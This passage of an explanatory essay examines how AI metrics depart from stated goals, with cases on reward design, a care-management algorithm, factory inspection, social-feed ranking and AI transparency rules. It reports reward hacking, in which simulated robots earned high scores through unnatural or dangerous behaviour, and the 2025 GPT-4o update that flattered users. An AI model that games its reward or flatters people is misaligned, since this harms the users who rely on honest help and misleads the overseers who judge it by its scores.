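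This standard is strict, because a reward that works in most placements still fails. It also helps explain why trial and error did not catch the problem. The program chose new positions for each agent, and only four of the 12 possible placements use opposite corners, the difficult case. A participant who trained one agent on the final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had proposed that a learning system should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and be cautious elsewhere. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this view.

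They also report that 68% of participants "overfit" their reward to a learning algorithm. That is 15 of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier placements. Each of the 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per run, and the submitted reward gave 0.2. But a difference of four steps per run was enough to count, and the test didn't take into account which algorithm the participant had chosen. The 68% is therefore better evidence that rewards transfer poorly between algorithms than that participants chose bad rewards for their own algorithm.

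A separate simulation supports this interpretation. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them, then changed how much later rewards counted relative to immediate ones and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, meaning they were almost unrelated.

Specialists usually write rewards by trial and error outside the experiment too. In a survey of 24 specialists, 92% had used this method for their most recent reward. Of Mozilla's respondents, 92% said they understood their metric, but understanding a metric does not ensure that it matches the goal. The participants in Hungry Thirsty had been told the goal and had entered all four numbers in the reward themselves, yet more than half submitted a reward that did not match the goal.

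### The crash rate a reward would accept

Students working for an hour might make mistakes that a research team would avoid. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021; final version in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) examined rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, dated 2017 to 2020. Knox and colleagues studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the original researchers. They devised eight checks. The first four identify definite faults, and the other four give warnings.

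| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than for outcomes | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| Preference order | A worse trip that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards favoured crashing halfway over staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of too many crashes | All 9 accepted more than the estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 |
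| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes left out, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 teams that described their process |
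| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task or reward | 9 of 10 publications |

One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so road-safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Six of the other eight favoured the crash. One of these six, designed by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka for a simulated roundabout, deducted 10 points for a collision, which the car could regain in about 0.2 seconds of driving.

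The risk-tolerance check turns a reward into a crash rate. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated car to cross a junction. It lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit:

- successful crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
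- staying parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

This reward correctly ranks parking above crashing. Now let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p), or about 5.06, crossings for every crash. Adding the half-crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 crossings, each about 0.02 km long, so the car travels about 0.11 km per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes in 16% of its attempts is better than one that stays parked.

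A car trained on the reward will not necessarily crash that often, because a safe crossing still earns far more than a crash. The fault matters if the car never learns to cross safely, because the reward would then still favour sending it out.

To accept no more than one crash per 1,000 km, or 50,000 crossings, a designer would have to raise the crash penalty in Isele's reward from 10 points to about 90,000. Knox and colleagues accept that a car in training, which crashes a lot at first, can then learn never to move. They suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value as the car improves. They did not test either suggestion, but both would let a designer state the intended level of safety without making it impossible for the car to learn.

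### Helping specialists see the mismatch

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards except these checks, and called one of them impractical to carry out by hand in so complex a setting. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a score that a computer can calculate. A person who knows the task compares pairs of behaviours, and the "trajectory alignment coefficient" measures how far the reward agrees:

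coefficient = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) )

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

In their example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, with no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the coefficient counts all pairs equally, a reward that reversed only two almost identical safe trips could also score 0.67. A designer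 therefore needs to look at which pairs the rankings disagree on as well as at the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with eleven practitioners in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw a ranking of 12 behaviours and repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. Given only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 93% with the coefficient and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. With the coefficient, their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the true score, so the coefficient came close to revealing the answer, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes.

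*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, adjusted eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. All 11 practitioners could see how many points their reward gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The six people's rewards produced landings on the target in an average of 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five.

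The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. A second person's success would have doubled the group's average, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work also remained laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore then trained reward models directly on the expert's comparisons. With this method the practitioner does not have to set weights, but the result still depends on which behaviours the expert sees.

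A language model can now do the trial and error of designing rewards. It writes several rewards as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and reports that only four of 30 design choices clearly improved scores. It also tests whether agents with high scores behave well. In simulated tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

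The only two raters were members of the research team. But the team also wrote scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark was at least partly at fault. Automating the revisions does not help if the score that guides them is a poor proxy.

### Would professional teams do better?

The 53% is not an estimate for any industry. Booth's participants worked alone for an hour, whereas a product team has weeks, colleagues who can object and chances to watch the system fail. Trial and error catches some mistakes, and Knox and colleagues suggest this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. On the other hand, the participants had only four numbers to set, and someone had already defined the goal.

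Real-world goals are hard to express as a reward. Knox and colleagues tried to define a reward for progress towards a destination, starting with the share of the route completed. Under that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway would get the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

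Because the experiments supply the goal, they also leave out the stage where CarCorp's teams went wrong, when they replaced one target variable with another. They test only the last step, turning a defined goal into a training objective. The specialists' failures are more worrying because this should be the easiest step to get right.

No survey of builders has had a known goal to check the answers against. Booth and colleagues' results compare participants' rewards with a known goal, but not with how confident each participant was. Researchers repeating the experiment could ask participants whether their reward matches the goal, then calculate whether it does, to measure how often a builder's "yes" is correct.

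## Deployed systems where the gap was measured or admitted

In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, researchers could compare each reward with the goal because they had defined the goal themselves. The goal of a system in everyday use is usually just a phrase in a brochure or a company statement. But researchers can sometimes measure something much closer to that goal than the builders' metric is, and occasionally a company does so itself or admits a mistake. Of the four cases in the table, three concern systems in use, and the factory case is a test on stored production data.

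| System | Stated goal | Metric | Closer measure of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Find patients with complex health needs | Next year's cost of care | Patients' illnesses and test results |
| Factory inspection | Remove false alarms without missing faults | A standard score for separating the two | Faults missed and false alarms removed |
| Social feeds | Show people the posts they prefer | Predicted clicks, likes, replies and viewing time | Users' answers about individual posts |
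| Chat assistant | Help people explore ideas and make decisions | Several reward signals, including users' ratings | Judgements of how the model behaves |

### Cost of care as a proxy for need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Health systems use software to choose candidates because places are expensive. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product of this type. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

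The product's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital's data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, which outsiders rarely see. When they compared the scores with health records, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at equal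 scores.

The algorithm did well on its own metric, the accuracy of its cost predictions. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But equal costs did not mean equal illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected the difference, just as forecasting views more accurately would not have helped the invented video site.

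To find out how much the target variable mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
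|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The models differ much less in the other columns, and the one trained on total costs captured slightly more of the avoidable costs than the one trained on illness. The simple proxy test described earlier for the diabetes model checks whether the proxy also predicts related outcomes. A builder who ran that test on cost would probably have found the results reassuring, because the fault becomes obvious only when somebody compares patients by race.

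The paper also gives a larger estimate of the effect on enrolment, from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses already in the records, which a real model would have to predict, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

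Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The developer obviously knew that its product predicted cost and had a reasonable defence. These programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, but Obermeyer and colleagues present the bias as inadvertent. If Mozilla's researchers had asked, one of the developer's engineers could have sincerely said that they understood the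 metric and that it matched the goal.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients in its national data and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two groups then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

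That improvement was measured on stored data, and in 2019 the researchers were planning unpaid work with the developer to build a better target into a later version. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, published in 2024, still describes care-management tools as often designed to predict future spending.

Other researchers have since used the case to test methods for detecting a badly chosen target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies one method, AEquity, to 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The paper reports that this sample was enough to identify which of the three outcomes in the table would produce the least bias. A builder could run such a check on a small sample before training a full model, although it can only compare recorded outcomes.

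*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check of validity would have approved cost as a measure. This is true if the reviewer asks whether cost measures the use of health care, but less convincing if the question is whether it measures need, because comparing scores with patients' illnesses is itself a conventional check, and it exposed the problem. It is harder to think of making that comparison separately for each group.

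### A metric built from a factory's requirements

Circuit board factories use camera systems to check the soldering. The systems send anything suspicious to a human inspector, and most of these alarms are false. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) tested models that would dismiss false alarms before they reached the inspector. Both worked at Siemens and used production data in which about 99% of the alarms were false.

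The factory cares about volume reduction (v), the share of false alarms that the model removes, and the slip rate (s), the share of real faults that it wrongly dismisses. Pfab and Rothering aimed to remove at least 40% of false alarms while missing no more than 1% of real faults, which they considered realistic requirements for a factory.

They built one set of models with a standard metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUC. This summarises how precise a model's fault reports remain as it catches more of the real faults, across every possible cut-off between "fault" and "false alarm". (It is a different measure from the area under the ROC curve used by one of Guerdan's interviewees.) They built a second set with metrics based on the factory's requirements. The simplest of these is constrained volume reduction:

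cV = v, if s is below 1%

cV = 0.01 − s, otherwise

A negative score means the model misses too many faults. The table shows averages over ten runs. XGBoost and random forests are common methods that combine many decision trees, and the balanced version is for data in which one outcome is rare.

| Model | Built with | Accuracy | AUC | cV | Faults missed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
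| XGBoost | Standard metric | 99.3% | 0.909 | −0.068 | 7.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | Requirements | 59.9% | 0.872 | 0.160 | 1.5% | 59.6% |
| Random forest | Standard metric | 98.3% | 0.842 | −0.047 | 5.7% | 98.3% |
| Random forest | Requirements | 89.8% | 0.799 | 0.611 | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| Balanced random forest | Standard metric | 96.4% | 0.713 | −0.042 | 5.2% | 96.4% |
| Balanced random forest | Requirements | 79.9% | 0.704 | 0.423 | 0.8% | 79.7% |
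| Dismisses every alarm | None | 99.2% | 0.504 | −0.990 | 100% | 100% |

The XGBoost model in the first row has the best AUC and accuracy, but misses nearly eight times as many faults as the requirement allows. The random forest built from the requirements has a much lower AUC but meets both targets on average.

Suppose 80 of 10,000 alarms are real faults. The first XGBoost model misses about six faults and leaves about 70 false alarms to inspect. The random forest misses about one fault and leaves about 1,020 false alarms. With the random forest, the factory would inspect roughly 175 more false alarms for each extra fault it caught. The extra inspections could be worthwhile if a faulty board causes expensive damage later, or wasteful if a later test would catch it anyway. AUC does not reflect the cost of inspections or of missed faults, whereas somebody who sets a limit of 1% has to consider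 both.

The comparison somewhat favours the custom metric. Pfab and Rothering calculate cV directly from the slip rate and the volume reduction, so it was bound to follow them. The cut-off also accounts for part of the improvement. Two versions of an automatically designed model differed only in how they set the cut-off. Both had an AUC of 0.866, but one missed 11.3% of faults and the other 8.3%. Even a metric based on the requirements can miss the effect of the cut-off. One of the alternatives measured how many false alarms a model could remove at a slip rate of 1% with the perfect cut-off. It gave both XGBoost models 0.923, although neither met the slip target with its actual cut-off, so a useful metric has to score the system as the factory would run it.

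The two models that met the targets failed on later data. Pfab and Rothering chose them using the first half of the production records, then tested them on five successive parts of the second half. The balanced random forest missed between 5.3% and 9.4% of faults, and the ordinary one between 10.2% and 15.0%. The data had changed over time, which a random split of the earlier records did not reveal. The metric fitted the goal, but the researchers had calculated it on data that did not represent the period when the factory would use the models.

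Such a failure would be hard to notice in a live system, because the inspector's verdict identifies a false alarm and the software is meant to reduce the number of inspections. Pfab and Rothering suggest inspecting a random sample of the dismissed alarms. This would reduce the savings, but without it the factory might learn of missed faults only when boards failed.

Pfab and Rothering found this gap because they were looking for it. They reviewed four earlier studies of the same task, two of which relied mainly on accuracy. A program that dismisses every alarm scores 99.2% on that metric.

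### What platform staff know about engagement

Most large social media platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, meaning anything a user does with a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop about the alternatives. The 18 participants included people from seven platforms, and staff of Pinterest and LinkedIn helped write the paper.

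The core of a feed's ranking formula is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action, and the platform chooses the weights. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something.

| Level | What it guides | Typical measures |
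|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for the company or a team | Daily users, revenue |
| Holdback objective | A team's goals over 6 to 12 months, judged against users without the new features | Change in daily users |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a feature after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks or posts viewed |
| Value function | The order of posts in the feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

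Short-term engagement and long-term use can conflict. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen relative to the comparison group. A two-week launch test would probably have led both companies to favour the lower-quality content. Optimising a short-term metric can therefore harm a platform's own commercial interests, whatever the effect on users.

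The builders in this case knew about the gap. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, particularly on politics and health, and said this was an important problem. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones users called "bad for the world". In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

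Engagement is a useful signal. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose by 70%. But the normal feed used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so the experiment can't show what ranking by engagement alone would have done.

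A platform can also ask users about individual posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Few people see such a survey, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms already did this. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. A platform that weighted these predictions heavily would be optimising a weak estimate of what users think.

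Cunningham and colleagues openly favour greater use of these signals, and the workshop's organisers made the editorial decisions. Much of the public evidence they cite comes from leaked Facebook documents, so we know more about Facebook than about its competitors. Even so, the people with access to private data agreed that engagement and quality often conflict, which outsiders could not have established on their own.

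### What users say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap at Twitter (now X) from outside the company. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

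The table gives the main differences, expressed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. A positive number means the engagement feed scored higher than the chronological one.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
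| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.06 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45. By their own ratings, then, participants got almost no benefit from the ranking, and on politics they preferred no ranking. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking would have been a clear success by the company's metric.

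Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that ranked tweets this way might therefore show people less of what their opponents think.

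The simulation could draw on only 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, whereas Twitter could draw on far more. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Answering detailed questions about 20 tweets is also quite different from scrolling through a feed.

People's answers are also imperfect evidence of what they value. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, because answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. A person might say they want fewer angry political tweets because it sounds responsible, and still be glad to have read them. Answers can depend on wording too. Participants in Cunningham's workshop had found that asking whether a user likes a post produces very different answers from asking whether it is good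 for the world. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook was using the survey partly to justify a decision it had already made.

Clicks and survey answers are both proxies for what people value. When they disagree, a platform cannot treat them as interchangeable, but the disagreement alone does not show which is the better proxy. For political tweets, the case for the survey answers seems stronger, because readers also reported feeling angrier, and few people open an app to get angry. For tweets in general, the two measures hardly conflicted.

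In a more recent two-month experiment, researchers looked for a feed that does well on several measures at once (Northwestern University, 2026). They compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed using the platform. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, 2026) studied the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American X users. They call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and trace the mismatch to tensions within engagement.

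### The ChatGPT update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, states that ChatGPT's goal is to help users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", and in it OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

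In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its chat models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

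For example, suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can reply with honest criticism or flattery.

| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Flattery | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Flattering answers score higher once user feedback has more than about 43% of the weight. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model and both signals are sensible on their own. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights.

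The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks the combination may have caused the problem. A team that tests one change at a time can miss this kind of interaction, as in the invented example of the search component and the prompt.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release generally gave good results, but none specifically measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI also compared the update with the existing version by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward in training the update. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that uses the same ratings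 will score the result as an improvement. A crime model that uses arrests for both training and testing has the same flaw.

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had no metric that would have confirmed the testers' doubts. The numbers it did have were favourable, and it released the update because users had responded well. The company later described this as "the wrong call". The episode supports the argument of van der Maden and colleagues that informal checks can catch problems nobody has thought to measure, but it also shows that these checks achieve little if a company overrules them whenever the numbers look good.

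OpenAI did not report in either account how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a rare bad effect could have reached many people. The explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment, which outsiders could not check without the training data. The admission that it overruled its testers is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

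OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when tests with users look good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a quick rating, since a person may enjoy flattery today and later regret the decision it encouraged. But some people stay satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees with them, and the company would have to wait months for the data. The promise to block releases addresses the failure more directly, though its value depends on what OpenAI does the next time users like a model that its testers distrust.

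### How the cases came to light

None of these cases came from a random sample of AI systems. Obermeyer and colleagues reported a striking racial disparity, and a study that found cost to be a fair measure of need would have attracted far less attention. Facebook employees leaked documents about problems, and OpenAI had to explain an update it had just withdrawn. Pfab and Rothering chose their factory task to demonstrate weaknesses in common research methods. So, as with Thomas and Uminsky's examples, we can't use these cases to estimate how common bad metrics are or to judge whether Mozilla's 32% is too high or too low.

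The gaps also differ in how easy they were to notice. ChatGPT's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. A patient who missed a place in a care programme could not have known that healthier people had the same score. Finding this required the scores, the training objective and the medical records of almost 50,000 people. The known cases probably over-represent gaps that users can see, because gaps that appear only in a comparison between groups may go unnoticed for years.

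The measurements are still good evidence of how a gap arises and how large it can be. They can also support cautious predictions about similar systems. For example, another tool that predicts the cost of care is likely to have a similar bias if equally sick people in that country receive unequal care and its builders have not corrected for it. To estimate how often metrics depart from goals, researchers would need to choose deployed systems before knowing whether anything is wrong, then measure the goal separately in each one.

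## What builders disclose about the objective, and what the law asks

Obermeyer and colleagues had both a care-management tool's training objective and patients' records, so they could show that the tool predicted cost. Outsiders usually have neither. They may suspect that a system's metric differs from its stated goal, but they can't check unless someone tells them the metric. Builders in the Mozilla survey rarely disclosed it.

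### What people want to know

Smith and colleagues used invented scenarios in a workshop with users of generative AI. In one, Jordan asks a shopping site's chatbot for running shoes under $100. It recommends a $140 pair as "an excellent match", and Jordan wonders whether the choice reflects his preferences or the company's interests. He is asking about the chatbot's objective, but the objective was not among the 13 transparency features offered to participants, which were the same as those in the researchers' survey.

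A plain-language explanation might be that the shoes suit Jordan's running style, which could be true even if the shop had picked them for their profit margin. The system prompt (the instructions a company gives the model before a conversation starts) would be more useful if it contained an instruction to favour expensive shoes, but it still wouldn't show what the developer had rewarded during training.

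In the survey, policymakers came between builders and users. Of the policymakers, 49% said current practices reflect their needs very well, and their average gap between a feature's importance and its availability was 22 points. (The note to one chart gives slightly higher averages for all three groups, in the same order.) For each feature, the calculation is:

gap = importance − 100 × yes / (yes + no)

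Importance is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5, converted to 0 to 100. "Yes" and "no" are the numbers of people who said an AI tool they used did or did not provide the feature. People who didn't know are left out.

Suppose 100 people give independent audits an average rating of 4.4, which converts to 85. If 30 say their tool has audits, 20 say it doesn't and 50 don't know, availability is 60%, because the "don't know" answers are excluded, and the gap is 25. Counting those 50 as "no" would lower availability to 30% and raise the gap to 55. In the actual survey, 121 of the 400 participants did not know whether independent audits were available, and 97 did not know whether public documentation was. For features that users see on screen, between 10 and 35 participants did not know.

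If a future survey added the training objective as a feature, many people would probably answer "don't know" and drop out of the calculation. The gap could then look small because few people knew enough to report one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a percentage from a rating makes the gap's size hard to interpret.

Users might not notice the objective even if developers published it. Developers describe a model's training, performance and limits in documents called model cards, but only 32% of users knew of them, compared with 76% of builders.

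Developers have also become less open overall. Smith and colleagues cite Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. Scores fell by an average of 17 points between 2024 and 2025. This could be because companies withheld details of their training data, so the drop does not show whether they said less about their objectives.

### What designers would provide

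*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2021 survey of 40 people who design, build or manage algorithmic systems, and interviews with 22 of them in the same period. Both covered a draft of IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE that defines levels of transparency for users, from 0 (almost none) to 5.

| Level | What users receive | Called it difficult | Likely to provide it |
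|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information, including general principles of operation | 6 of 32 | No figure |
| 2 | Interactive training material | 16 of 32 | 10 of 40 |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the system's latest activity | 11 of 31 | 10 of 40 |
| 4 | A brief explanation of its activity in a given situation | 12 of 31 | 14 of 40 |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | 26 of 32 | 10 of 40 |

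None of the levels specifically requires a company to disclose the objective. A company could state it under level 1 as a general principle of operation, and 17 of 32 respondents called that level easy. The higher levels mostly cover explanations of particular behaviour, and a company could explain every recommendation without revealing what it had optimised. On the invented video site, for example, "we suggested this because you watched similar videos" could be true whether the recommender maximised views or the number of viewers who were glad they watched.

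Schor and colleagues asked each interviewee about one of levels 1 to 3, in a scenario about either moderating videos or refusing loans. Four of the 22 found the level they were asked about appropriate, and half accepted it with conditions. One thought rejected borrowers would be frustrated unless they also learned how to improve their chances. Another imagined a malicious engineer who had several true reasons for a refusal and gave the applicant the most offensive one. A company could also disclose its objectives selectively. If it trained a chatbot on correctness, safety and users' approval, it could truthfully tell the public about the first two and omit the third.

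Of the 40 survey respondents, 24 said lack of time would prevent them from providing these levels, and 18 said a clash with other priorities would. Their reluctance therefore seems to come at least partly from what their employers give them time to do. Stating an objective takes much less work than building a continuous explanation, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for omitting the objective. But Schor and colleagues did not ask about objectives, and they recruited partly through their own contacts, mostly in Europe. The study is better evidence of why designers resist a general standard than of whether they would disclose a metric.

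### What the AI Act requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act leaves less to designers' discretion. It addresses the objective where it requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to keep technical documentation. This requirement is separate from Article 50, the Act's best-known transparency rule, which mainly ensures that people know when they are dealing with AI or looking at its output.

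The European Commission's online text of *Annex IV* lists what this file must contain for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit, as well as AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The table applies five of the requirements to the American care-management tool. The Act did not cover that tool. The entries are invented but consistent with what Obermeyer and colleagues found.

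| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Find patients with complex health needs |
| What the system is "designed to optimise for" | Accuracy in predicting next year's cost of care |
| Metrics for accuracy and possible discrimination | Error in predicted cost, overall and by race |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Similar for Black and white patients |
| Why the performance metrics are appropriate | The industry judges such tools by their cost predictions |

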